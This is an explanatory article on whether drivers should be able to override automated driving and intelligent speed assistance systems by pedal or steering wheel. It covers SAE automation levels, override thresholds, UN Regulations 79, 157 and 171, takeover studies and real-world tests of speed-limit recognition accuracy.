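# Driver override by pedal or steering wheel: is it a sound safety design when the automated system may be wrong?

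## What happens when a driver presses a pedal or turns the wheel against an automated system?

Many cars can now brake, steer or hold a speed by themselves for part of a journey. Almost all of them still have pedals and a steering wheel, which the driver can use to override the automated system. An override is a pedal or steering input from the driver that takes precedence over what the system is doing, whether or not the system then switches off. For example, a driver can override cruise control by pressing the accelerator to go faster than the set speed, or override a lane-keeping system by pulling the wheel to the left while the system steers to the right.

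Carmakers provide overrides because automated systems make mistakes, but drivers make mistakes too. For example, a car on a motorway may begin to brake hard by itself because its sensors have detected something ahead. What they detected may be a stationary car, a patch of shadow or an overhead sign. The driver has perhaps a second or two to decide whether to override the braking, which in many cars takes a firm press on the accelerator.

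### Who watches the road and who must act

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), an engineering standard, provides the usual terms for dividing the work between human and machine. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). SAE replaced that edition in April 2021 but kept the six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for overrides, and they differ in who watches the road and who must act when the automation cannot handle a situation.

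At Level 2, commonly known as driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The driver remains responsible and must step in at once when something goes wrong, even without a warning.

At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The human doesn't have to watch but must stay ready to resume driving. When the system nears its limits, it warns the human to take over. This warning is called a takeover request, or a transition demand in UN Regulation 157. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) specifies that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping, and the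 person in the driver's seat is a passenger while it is engaged.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision, does not count towards a car's level of driving automation because it acts only for a moment. A car at any level can have AEB, so the braking car on the motorway could be an ordinary one with a human driving.

A system's automation level describes what the manufacturer intended, and the driver may not do what that level requires. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep but still counts as the person ready to take over. People also lose track of which level is active. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive near Gothenburg in a Volvo that offered a Level 2 system and an imitation Level 3 system, in which a hidden human did the driving. Drivers confused the modes with both of the dashboard designs tested, and *Mind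 Over Matter* attributes much of the confusion to their prior beliefs about such systems. A sample of 16 is too small to show how common the confusion is, but it does mean that some drivers will override a system while mistaken about which level is active.

### From the pedal to the wheels

One sensor measures how far the accelerator pedal has travelled, another detects use of the brake, and a third in the steering column measures torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands. Software compares the reading with an override threshold, the force, travel or duration that an input must exceed before the system treats it as intentional. The software then has to reconcile the driver's input with the system's own command.

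The simplest response is for the system to switch off. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners fit to ordinary production cars, is a clear example because its developer, comma.ai, publishes the code. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai post about older hardware, describes a small separate processor between openpilot's main computer and the car's internal network. The processor keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control sets it, and steering and speed commands can reach the car only while it is set. Pressing the brake always clears it. If openpilot were braking for the doubtful object and the driver touched the brake pedal, openpilot's commands would stop and the driver would control the braking from then on. The neural network that interprets the camera image is not involved, so a perception error cannot keep the brake pedal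 from working.

Another method is priority, where the system stays on but one command overrides the other. With many cruise controls, the driver can press the accelerator to go faster than the system would, and the car returns to the set speed when the driver releases the pedal. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot also stay engaged when the driver presses the accelerator. Stock openpilot, as the post describes it, cancels instead.

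When the steering wheel is mechanically connected to the road wheels, the driver and the assistance motor act on the same mechanism, so their torques add. If the motor applies 3 newton-metres to the left and the driver applies 5 to the right, the net torque is 2 newton-metres to the right. The wheel turns right, and the driver feels the motor's resistance. Power steering makes the real figures more complicated. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review of the field, covers systems that also use the driver's torque to compute how much assistance to supply, and one that uses it to determine whether the machine should lead or follow.

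Engineers can also blend the two commands by weight:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{driver}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{system}}$$

Here $u$ is what the car carries out and $\alpha$ is the driver's share, from 0 to 1. Switching the system off makes $\alpha$ jump from 0 to 1, which can itself disturb the car. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) uses a linear blend instead of on/off switching because switching could make the torque at the front wheels rise or fall abruptly. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) caps the driver's share of steering authority at 30%, then 60%, then 90% or 100%, as the driver shows the ability to handle the car. Its baseline hands over full authority at the first intervention. A 30% cap restrains a clumsy driver, but it restrains a competent one just as much until the software recognises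 the competence. If the system is steering toward a barrier, that delay could keep the driver from turning away in time.

### Override, takeover and disengagement

People often use "override", "takeover" and "disengagement" interchangeably, which causes confusion. In a takeover, the driving task passes from the system to the human, and either can start it. Disengagement is when the system switches off. An override may lead to both or to neither. For example, a driver who accelerates past the set speed and then eases off the accelerator has overridden the system without taking over. A driver can also take over without touching a pedal or the wheel, by pressing the cancel button.

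A takeover also takes time. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) defines the transition as a process and a period. At the lower levels of automation, drivers start takeovers much more often than systems do, sometimes only because they dislike the car's driving style, according to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024). That paper uses "intervention" only for a short correction after which the driver hands control back. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, makes a similar distinction with the example of a car that is parking itself. The driver pauses the car while a group of preschoolers walks past, and it then resumes, whereas an emergency stop would have ended the manoeuvre.

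Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, reviewed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 driving, excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. When the driver braked or steered, the first input came before disengagement in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, or about two and a half metres at motorway speed, so the gap seldom matters to the car's path. The order does matter to anyone using the log to work out whether the driver acted against a working system or after it had disengaged. The log needs careful reading, though, because the recorded order partly reflects how each system processes inputs.

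### Six ways it can end

When an automated system brakes for an object, it is right if the object is real and the braking is necessary, and wrong if nothing is there.

| | Driver intervenes well | Driver intervenes badly | Driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System right** (object is real) | Brakes harder, or steers into a lane known to be clear | Presses the accelerator and cancels the braking | The car stops, or hits the object more slowly |
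| **System wrong** (nothing there) | Presses the accelerator; the car regains speed | Swerves into an occupied lane | The car slows for nothing; traffic behind may hit it |

When the object is real, a good intervention adds to what the system is already doing. Doing nothing is also reasonable then, since the system completes the braking on its own. A harmful override is an input that makes the outcome worse than the system's own action would have. For example, a van ahead changes lanes and uncovers a stationary car, and the automatic braking starts before the driver has noticed the car. The driver, startled and seeing what looks like an open road, presses the accelerator.

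If the system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, a driver who looks ahead, sees an empty road and accelerates corrects the error, which matters particularly if a lorry is close behind. If the driver does nothing, the braking causes only a fright on an empty road but possibly a rear-end collision in dense traffic. People tend to forget that an override can also do harm when the system is wrong. A driver who swerves to avoid the phantom obstacle and hits a car in the next lane has probably done more damage than a few seconds of unnecessary braking would have.

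The driver does not know which row applies, and the software cannot determine it either. Pressing the pedal does not resolve the uncertainty, because the same movement saves the car in the bottom row and causes the crash in the top row. How much weight each cell should get depends on how often that case occurs and how severe the outcome is, so it must be calculated.

The table leaves out a worse kind of error, in which the object is real and the car does not brake at all. This is a silent failure, an error that the system does not detect and so gives no warning about. Without a takeover request or a jolt, the driver has to notice that the car isn't braking, and if the driver does nothing, the car hits the object at full speed. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns openpilot's users that its steering may not avoid stopped or slow vehicles, pedestrians or construction barriers.

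Wang and Zhou's recordings contain possible examples of silent failure. Among 749 safety-critical cases that they reviewed separately, 323 involved a car closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the logged signals. These cases are only candidates because Wang and Zhou could not identify the cause and had no access to the factory systems' internal choice of target. The recordings consist of takeovers, so a failure that nobody acted on would probably not appear among them.

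### The two claims

The case for a strong override is that a driver must be able to stop an unsafe automated action at once. The best argument for it is that the system can fail without detecting the failure. If the software had to detect its own error before giving up control, the driver would lose authority in exactly those cases. SAE International reasons similarly that a Level 3 system should hand over control on request because the human may notice a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. SAE's description of the system's role at each of Levels 1 to 3 includes disengaging immediately when the driver asks.

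An opposing argument is that the driver's action may itself be unsafe. SAE accepts this at Level 4, where the system may delay giving up control. In a tight curve, the car may release the steering gradually as the driver's own steering shows that they are engaged. In a fast convoy with small gaps, it may leave the convoy before handing over control, since a human may be unable to drive safely at such distances. ISO/SAE International goes further and allows a Level 4 or 5 design to prevent the user from taking over driving at all, to reduce crash risk.

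Some evidence that people bring to the second claim is a reason not to rely on the override, rather than a reason to remove it. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that expecting supervisors to react instantly to rare faults means asking them to be superhuman. That seems right, but a driver who catches one fault in three is still better than no driver, provided the driver does not also cause new crashes.

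Another tempting figure comes from the takeover recordings. In 2,031 of them the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, and in 78.5% of these the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if both vehicles keep their present speed and course) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. It looks as if the humans made things worse. Mostly it may show that braking takes time. Time to collision is the gap $s$ divided by the closing speed $c$, and if the driver brakes harder than the vehicle ahead by an amount $b$, it changes at the rate

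$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

If the gap is 40 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and that speed falls at a rate $b$ of 2 metres per second squared, the car stops closing after 25 metres, with 15 to spare. Yet the time to collision falls from 4 seconds to about 3.9 over roughly the first second, then rises. Time to collision can therefore fall even when the response is adequate. The drivers in these recordings had also often stepped in because a conflict was already growing. Calling their overrides harmful would require knowing what the system would have done without them, which the recordings don't show.

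### Brake, accelerator and steering

The two claims do not apply equally to every control. A mistaken press on the brake slows the car, and the main danger is a collision with the vehicle behind. Where one switch controls all the automation, as in openpilot's older design, braking also turns off the automated steering, which is awkward in a bend if the driver's hands are off the wheel.

Pressing the accelerator adds speed and opposes automatic braking, so a mistaken press makes a collision more likely and more severe. The driver's intent is also less clear, since they may want to cancel the system or just go a little faster for a while. Wang and Zhou left accelerator presses out of their timing analysis because cars differ so much in how they respond to them.

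Steering can quickly move the car into space that someone else may occupy. According to its current *Safety* documentation, comma.ai limits openpilot's steering so that shifting the car one metre sideways takes 0.9 seconds of maximum steering effort. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so a steering error within that limit can carry it over the line in under a second. This is a good reason to let the driver resist the system's steering. But a startled driver can turn the wheel faster than the limit allows, because the limit applies only to openpilot's commands.

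Several systems also use torque on the steering wheel to check that the driver is attentive, so drivers often apply small forces to it without meaning to change anything. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study among Tesla users, one driver explained that when the car prompts for a nudge in a curve, nudging slightly too hard turns Autopilot off before the curve ends.

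## How do designers tell a deliberate override from an accidental one?

A sensor in the steering column measures how hard and for how long a driver turns the wheel, but not why. A knee that bumps the wheel while the driver reaches for a dropped phone can produce the same reading as the start of a swerve around a pedestrian. The Tesla driver who lost Autopilot partway through a curve had nudged the wheel only to show attention, but the nudge crossed the override threshold and the software treated it as steering.

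If the override threshold is too low, a knee or a startled grip can switch off a system that was working, perhaps while nobody is watching the road. A threshold that is too high lets the system keep steering towards a barrier even though the driver has seen it and is pulling on the wheel. A pull below the threshold may still turn the wheel a little, but a motor holding a target angle resists more the harder the driver pulls, until the software allows the override or the motor reaches its limit.

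Requiring the force on the pedal or steering wheel to last for a minimum time filters out many accidental bumps, but it also delays every real override. At 110 km/h, a car travels about nine metres during a 0.3-second delay.

### Weighing the two errors

The expected harm from a threshold $T$ is roughly

$$C(T) = n_a\,c_a\,P(\text{accidental input} > T) + n_d\,c_d\,P(\text{deliberate input} < T)$$

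Here $n_a$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of accidental and deliberate inputs, $c_a$ is the harm from switching the system off after an accidental input, and $c_d$ is the harm from ignoring a deliberate one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 accidental touches for every urgent override, and that ignoring the urgent override causes 200 units of harm. With a threshold of 15 newtons, 10% of the accidental touches switch the system off, and the system misses 1% of the urgent overrides. At 30 newtons, the figures are 1% and 5%. If the driver is watching the road, an accidental switch-off is a nuisance that causes perhaps half a unit of harm. The total harm is then 7 units at 15 newtons and 10.5 at 30, so the lower threshold is better. If the driver is watching a film, an accidental switch-off might cause 10 units of harm. The totals are then 102 and 20, so the higher threshold is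 much better.

No single threshold suits both a driver who is looking at the road and one who isn't, so designers have good reason to use that information when the system can detect it.

### Each control under Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires manufacturers to use it. UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, through which governments agree on common rules for approving vehicles. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation that drives at up to 130 km/h on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. (A broader UN regulation on automated driving followed in 2026.)

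Under Regulation 157, a pull on the wheel overrides the automated steering once it exceeds a set force for a set duration. Manufacturers choose both figures, but they must vary them with the driver's attentiveness and justify them to the body that tests the vehicle. A driver counts as attentive when looking at the mirrors, looking mainly at the road ahead, or making head movements mainly directed towards driving. The regulation does not specify whether attentiveness should raise or lower the threshold, but presumably an attentive driver should need less force.

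Force on the steering wheel switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel, so a bump from a knee should not leave the car without a driver. The regulation also lets the system weaken an input that would cause an imminent collision, or delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre.

The brake has a simpler test. The driver's braking overrides the system's speed control if it slows the car more than the system is already doing, whether or not the driver is attentive. A light touch during hard automatic braking therefore doesn't weaken the braking, as it could in openpilot's older design, where any press of the brake stopped the software's commands. The lenient test makes sense because a mistaken press only slows the car, while delaying a necessary one could cause a crash. The driver can also use any brake to keep a stopped car from moving.

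The regulation's rules for the accelerator are more cautious. Manufacturers may let it override the speed control but don't have to, and pressing it must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements, such as avoiding preventable collisions. A driver with no hands on the wheel can therefore use the accelerator to go faster only within what the system can still handle. With hands on the wheel, an accelerator or brake override switches the automation off, and the driver does all the driving.

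If the driver's hands are off the wheel, pressing a pedal leaves the automated steering on, so braking in a bend doesn't leave the car without steering. A press that exceeds a threshold meant to exclude unintended presses also starts a takeover request. Switching on the direction indicator does the same, since it suggests that the driver wants to change lanes. During the request, the system keeps driving and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. The driver no longer needs to pull against the motor and can end the automation by taking hold of the wheel while attentive.

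Responding to an ambiguous pedal press with a request to take over is sensible, because it gives the driver time to confirm the input. But the driver can't dismiss the request. It ends only when the automation switches off or the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. If the driver doesn't respond, that manoeuvre can start ten seconds after the request. An accidental press by a sleeping driver could therefore leave the car stationary on a motorway, so the pedals need a threshold even though pressing one doesn't switch the system off at once.

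The off switch has its own protection against accidental use. The regulation suggests a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The car must also make sure the driver has control of the steering at that moment, for example by checking for hands on the wheel.

### Fifty newtons for driver assistance

Unlike Regulation 157, the rules for driver assistance specify a steering force in newtons. Regulation 79 on steering equipment (UNECE, 2019) limits the force needed to override lane-keeping assistance to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. The same limit applies to emergency steering, in which the car steers itself to avoid a collision.

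UNECE's *Regulation No 79* (2008), which incorporates amendments up to 2005, already lets the driver override steering assistance "by deliberate action", for example to avoid an unforeseen object. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* reproduces a later UN text that contains the same sentence. But the word "deliberate" does not give an engineer a number to program. OICA, the carmakers' international association, called for objective thresholds in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), responding to a draft of the rules that required designers to suppress "excessive intervention" by the system.

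Carmakers and suppliers also tested a 50-newton override force on a bench, and according to OICA, all participants agreed that they could handle it easily. This is weak evidence for a safety limit because the industry ran the test itself, its summary doesn't give the number of participants, and someone at a bench who expects to pull has a much easier task than a frightened driver with one hand on the wheel.

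The 50-newton limit sets a maximum but no minimum, so it protects drivers from an override threshold that is too high but leaves manufacturers to avoid one that is too low. Regulation 157 explicitly requires systems to prevent unintended overrides but sets no numerical maximum. This difference suits the two levels of automation, because a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road and can correct an accidental switch-off, whereas a Level 3 driver may be reading.

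Regulation 79 also limits how abruptly lane-keeping assistance can move the car. Sideways acceleration is limited to about 3 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase, averaged over half a second, to 5 metres per second cubed. If the car starts with 0.8 metres of lane on either side and the system steers wrongly at those limits, the car reaches the line after about one second. A driver with both hands on the wheel may be able to resist in that time, but one who first has to find the wheel probably won't.

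Regulation 79 therefore requires the car to detect whether the driver is holding the wheel. The car must give a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go and an audible one within 30. If the driver still doesn't respond, the assistance switches off within another 30 seconds. Where the car detects hands by measuring torque, drivers learn to nudge the wheel to silence the warning. The designer then needs an override threshold above the force of those nudges but below 50 newtons, and the Tesla driver's complaint suggests that this range can be narrow in a curve.

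For newer Level 2 systems, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) keeps the 50-newton limit and adds rules for the pedals. It came into force on 22 September 2024. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an amendment that took effect the same day to separate its scope from that of Regulation 79.

| Driver's input | Level 3, Regulation 157 | Level 2, Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the wheel | Overrides steering above a force and duration that vary with attentiveness | Overrides steering assistance; the effort needed may not exceed 50 newtons |
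| Braking harder than the system | Overrides speed control and starts a takeover request | Overrides speed control, which stays off until the driver reactivates it |
| Accelerating harder than the system | May override speed control within limits; starts a takeover request | Overrides speed control, which resumes afterwards |
| Hands on the wheel during a pedal override | The whole system switches off | Steering assistance may continue |

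Regulation 171 has no takeover request after a pedal press because the Level 2 driver is always responsible. It treats the two pedals differently when the driver releases them. A driver who accelerates to pass a lorry probably wants the set speed back afterwards, but one who brakes may have seen a danger that the system missed, and the car could drive into it if it sped up again by itself.

The regulation also lets drivers make small steering corrections, such as moving around a pothole, without ending the assistance. The system may not assist above the country's highest speed limit. If the driver accelerates past that limit, the manufacturer must ensure the car stays controllable, for instance by not ending the steering assistance while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

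### Pedals, steering wheel or button

Making a control harder to operate by accident may also slow down drivers who mean to use it. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, measured how quickly drivers took over with different controls in a driving simulator. Thirty Norwegian drivers aged 23 to 38 each drove a motorway route three times at 110 km/h with simulated Level 3 automation. They could take over only with the pedals in one run, only by turning the wheel in another, and only with a button on the wheel in another, in random order.

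The drivers kept their hands and feet off the controls until a takeover request came, five seconds before the car had to merge or leave the motorway. On the last run, they also came round a curve to find two crashed cars in their lane, again with five seconds' warning. Each driver faced the crashed cars only once, ten with each control.

| Control | Mean takeover time when merging | When leaving the motorway | With crashed cars ahead | Mean lowest time to collision | Collisions |
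|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.40 s | 1.61 s | 1.04 s | 3.07 s | 0 of 10 |
| Steering wheel | 2.38 s | 2.66 s | 2.00 s | 1.81 s | 1 of 10 |
| Button | 1.69 s | 1.55 s | 2.49 s | 1.35 s | 3 of 10 |

With crashed cars ahead, drivers using the button travelled on average about 44 metres further before taking over than drivers using the pedals. Part of that difference comes from one driver who took 6.64 seconds to press the button. Without that driver, the button's average time would be about 2.03 seconds, almost the same as the steering wheel's. The collisions are also too few to be strong evidence, since a split of three to none between two groups of ten would arise by chance about one time in five. The statistical evidence for a difference in time to collision between the pedals and the button is much stronger.

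The pedals also have a built-in advantage in this test, because a driver who takes over by braking has already started to slow the car, while one who presses a button still has to brake or steer. That helps in an emergency, but it doesn't mean people find pedals faster in general. When drivers were leaving the motorway, the button was marginally quicker than the pedals. Steering took longest in both ordinary manoeuvres. Karimi and colleagues suggest that steering may demand more thought and decision time, probably because moving sideways raises the risk of hitting surrounding vehicles.

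People seem to reach for the brake anyway. Karimi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Louw and others in which drivers in heavy fog could use any of the three controls. Most braked, and only a few used the button. A car that accepted only a well-protected button would have very few accidental overrides, but it would ignore what most drivers do first when alarmed. Regulation 157 avoids this problem by requiring the button and accepting the other controls too.

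The experiment does not show how often each control causes an accidental override, which designers also need to know. The drivers were told to wait for the request. On five occasions, somebody took over before it came, but the count doesn't separate accidents from impatience. The experiment also did not test what happens when a driver notices an error without any warning, which is the most important case for silent failures.

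### When only part of the system stops

Regulation 171 permits partial overrides, in which one function stops and another continues, so a driver who brakes doesn't suddenly have to steer as well. But the driver has more to keep track of. If speed control and steering assistance can each be on or off, the car has four possible states instead of two.

For example, a driver brakes behind a slow lorry and then releases the pedal. Braking has switched off the speed control, but the steering wheel still makes small corrections. The driver feels them, assumes the car is also keeping its distance, and looks away. When the lorry slows again, the car does not brake until automatic emergency braking activates. After a steering override, the driver can make the opposite mistake. The driver enters an exit ramp believing that all the automation is off, and the speed control then accelerates towards the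 motorway speed set earlier.

Drivers do lose track of such changes. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 drivers in a set-up that matches that of the Volvo study by Novakazi and colleagues described earlier. The two studies probably use the same drives, so they should not count as independent evidence. The Level 2 system switched off when the driver pressed the brake or held down the accelerator long enough, but a shorter press of the accelerator left it on.

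Three of the 16 drivers accidentally switched off the Level 2 system with a pedal, six times in total. They noticed only after a while and didn't understand the cause. One of them guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." A duration threshold on the accelerator is reasonable, but drivers can't feel through the pedal when they cross it.

Five drivers also took their hands off the wheel or let them hover beside it during Level 2 driving, although the instructions required them to hold on. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether these drivers had misunderstood the instructions, were testing the system or thought they were in Level 3.

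Another three were unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover from Level 3. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2 assistance, but it had returned to manual driving. Regulation 157 requires the same behaviour as the Volvo's. When the automation switches off, the car may not drop automatically into a function that keeps steering or controlling speed, although some steering support may fade out gradually and automatic emergency braking must stay available. A driver who wrongly expects Level 2 could let go of the wheel when nothing else is steering the car. Allowing the drop into Level 2 would instead surprise drivers who expect manual control, and a survey that Kim and colleagues cite found that drivers generally preferred to go from Level 3 to manual.

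Kim and colleagues did not compare partial overrides with complete ones, so this evidence bears on partial overrides only indirectly. They cite an experiment by Feldhütter and others in which drivers who alternated between two levels of automation made more mode errors than drivers who had only one. That makes it plausible that extra states within a single level would cause errors too.

Regulation 171 requires displays that do not cause mode confusion, but a clear display may not be enough. In an on-road study by Wilson and others, drivers failed to notice an accidental switch-off even though a sound accompanied the visual signal. They often discovered a change from the car's speed, such as when it didn't slow down as expected. After a partial override, drivers can notice the change late because the part of the system that is still running makes the car feel the same.

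## Why let the driver override a speed limiter whose speed-limit data may be wrong?

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) finds the speed limit from signs or maps, then either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car to that speed. The European Union has required ISA on every new car since July 2024. EU law also requires that drivers be able to exceed the limit the system finds, partly because that limit may be wrong.

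The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. Its introduction gives missing, vandalised and misplaced signs, bad weather and complicated local rules as reasons why the driver is always responsible for obeying the law. The argument is that a human must be the last safeguard while the data are imperfect. But a driver can use the same pedal press to override a false limit or to exceed a correct one, so errors in the data aren't enough to justify the override.

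### How a car finds the limit, and how it gets it wrong

The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* explains that most systems combine a camera that reads signs with a stored map of speed limits. The software compares the two and chooses a limit to display. Under the delegated regulation, a physical sign showing a number takes precedence over anything stored in the car. This is sensible, because a sign put up for roadworks is newer than the map.

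The camera can miss a sign behind a hedge or under snow, or read something it should ignore. Early systems read stickers on trailers, billboard advertisements and signs meant for other roads, according to the Auto.cz report *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů*. If the software mistakes a "60" sticker on a trailer for a road sign, the precedence rule lets that 60 replace a correct 110 from the map.

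Maps go out of date when a road authority changes a limit. Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the car's first seven years, after which they may charge a reasonable fee. A yearly update won't include roadworks that began last week. If snow also covers the temporary sign, the camera can't read the new limit and the car keeps the old one. The limit may therefore be wrong even when the map and camera don't conflict.

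Some limits depend on facts the car may not have. The regulation counts a sign as relevant if it applies to at least one lane of the carriageway, so the car may display the exit lane's limit to a driver going straight on. The system also doesn't have to account for limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. It may assume the most common case, which would give a driver towing a caravan a limit that is too high.

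### What EU law requires

The basic law, Regulation 2019/2144, requires that the driver can switch ISA off, that ISA comes back on each time the car starts, and that it does not prevent the driver from exceeding the speed it suggests. The European Commission lets manufacturers choose how the car responds to speeding.

| Type of feedback | When it starts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing symbol, then a sound | Symbol within 1.5 seconds; sound after 3 to 6 seconds, sooner the faster the car is going | Sound stops after 5 seconds at most |
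| Flashing symbol, then a pedal that vibrates or pushes back | Same delays | Pedal feedback stops after 12 seconds at most |
| Pedal that pushes back, with no symbol | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds at most |
| Speed control, which cuts engine power and in cars and vans may also brake | Within 1.5 seconds | Until the driver overrides it or switches it off |

Most cars only warn the driver, who can ignore the warning and use the accelerator normally. In a car with speed control, the driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder or deeper. Manufacturers are not allowed to require drivers to press the pedal to the floor, although a driver may choose that stricter setting.

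After an override, speed control stays suspended until the car's speed falls to the limit, the driver's foot has been off the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the system finds a lower limit. A driver who overrides one false limit may therefore have to override the next one too.

The off switch has a longer effect, since it can disable ISA for the rest of the journey. Many manufacturers have made it quick to use. Auto.cz describes Fords, Kias and BMWs in which the driver holds down a button on the steering wheel. Some drivers want ISA permanently off. Kosmo's *Tempowarner dauerhaft aus* reports a warning from DEKRA, a German inspection company, that the add-on modules sold for this purpose invalidate the car's approval for road use.

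To be approved, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. It must also recognise a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign, which is about 61 metres at 110 km/h. But these requirements apply only when the signs are undamaged and uncovered and there is no fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun. A system can therefore be approved without proving accurate in many of the conditions the Commission gives as its reason for relying on the driver.

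### How often the limit is wrong

In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, published results from three cars it had driven for just over 4,500 miles. It measured accuracy by distance, as the EU does, and by event, meaning whether the car showed the right limit each time the limit changed. The figures below come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

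| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham allowed each car two seconds to respond, so slow updates within the legally allowed time don't explain the lower figures.

The MG was wrong at 25.7% of speed-limit changes but for only 8.7% of the distance, so the errors must have ended before the next change or occurred mostly on short stretches between changes. Even a short error matters in a car with speed control, because the car starts to slow down as soon as it detects a lower limit.

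The size of the error matters as well. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph in either direction, while those of the BMW, the most accurate of the three, were much larger. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that all the cars displayed limits that don't exist in British law, including 5 mph and 100 mph. If ISA feeds such a number to adaptive cruise control, the car may brake or accelerate hard. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani suggests filtering out impossible limits, which seems easy and doesn't need a better camera.

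A test of three cars on British roads can't establish an error rate for Europe. According to Autocar, Thatcham considers the three systems representative of only 10% of those in new cars. The test does show that combining a camera with a map doesn't guarantee accuracy. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, says the MG ZS Hybrid uses this combination, and it describes the BMW i5 almost identically.

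Consumer safety ratings, which are separate from EU approval, may start to reward accuracy where the speed limit changes. A draft Euro NCAP protocol (2024) awards points to systems that are right at more than 80% of these changes over at least 2,000 kilometres. The Tesla would have just passed and the MG would have failed, although both meet the EU's distance requirement.

### The argument, premise by premise

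The argument for the override is that the speed-limit data are sometimes wrong, that the driver can see when they are wrong, and that correcting the error is quick and easy. Thatcham's results are good evidence for the first claim, but the claims about the driver are true only in some situations.

A driver on a motorway who sees "5 mph" on the dashboard knows at once that it's wrong. Drivers can also usually tell when a sign belongs to a parallel road. But a driver can't read a snow-covered sign any better than the camera can. A driver new to the area may not know a limit that the map records correctly, and one who missed a 30 mph sign may mistake the car's correct limit for an error.

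The accelerator override helps only when the system's limit is too low. Suppose the limit through roadworks is 50 km/h but the system uses 80. It then lets the car go up to 80 without warning, and the driver has to notice the error and slow down. A driver who has come to rely on the limiter may be slower to notice than one who never had it.

A false speed limit is quicker and easier to correct when the car only sounds a warning than when it brakes. A false warning means a few seconds of noise, but false braking can lead to a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with another car 30 metres behind it, and the system detects a 50 km/h sign on an exit road. Speed control may slow the car by up to 3 metres per second squared. If the driver overrides the braking with the accelerator after two seconds, the car has lost 6 metres per second and the gap has shrunk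 to 24 metres. Regaining speed at 2 metres per second squared takes another three seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 9 more metres, leaving 15 even if the driver behind does nothing. Without an override, after four seconds the gap is only 6 metres and the closing speed is 12 metres per second, so a collision is likely unless the driver behind brakes.

In this example the override helps only if the driver acts within a few seconds. The driver also has to recognise that a false speed limit caused the braking, because in many cars a firm press on the accelerator also cancels emergency braking.

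The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that drivers override mainly when the limit is wrong. Suppose that half of all errors give a limit that is too low, and that the driver overrides all of these but also chooses to speed past one in four correct limits. Combining these invented figures with the measured error rates, the MG's driver would make about 128 corrections and speed 186 times over 1,000 changes of limit, so speeding would account for 59% of the overrides. In the BMW, there would be about 48 corrections and 226 cases of speeding, or 82%.

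More accurate data would therefore make the override less useful, and a larger share of its use would be illegal. If a driver never means to speed, none of their overrides would be illegal, however accurate the data is. The case for the override therefore depends on the driver as well as the data.

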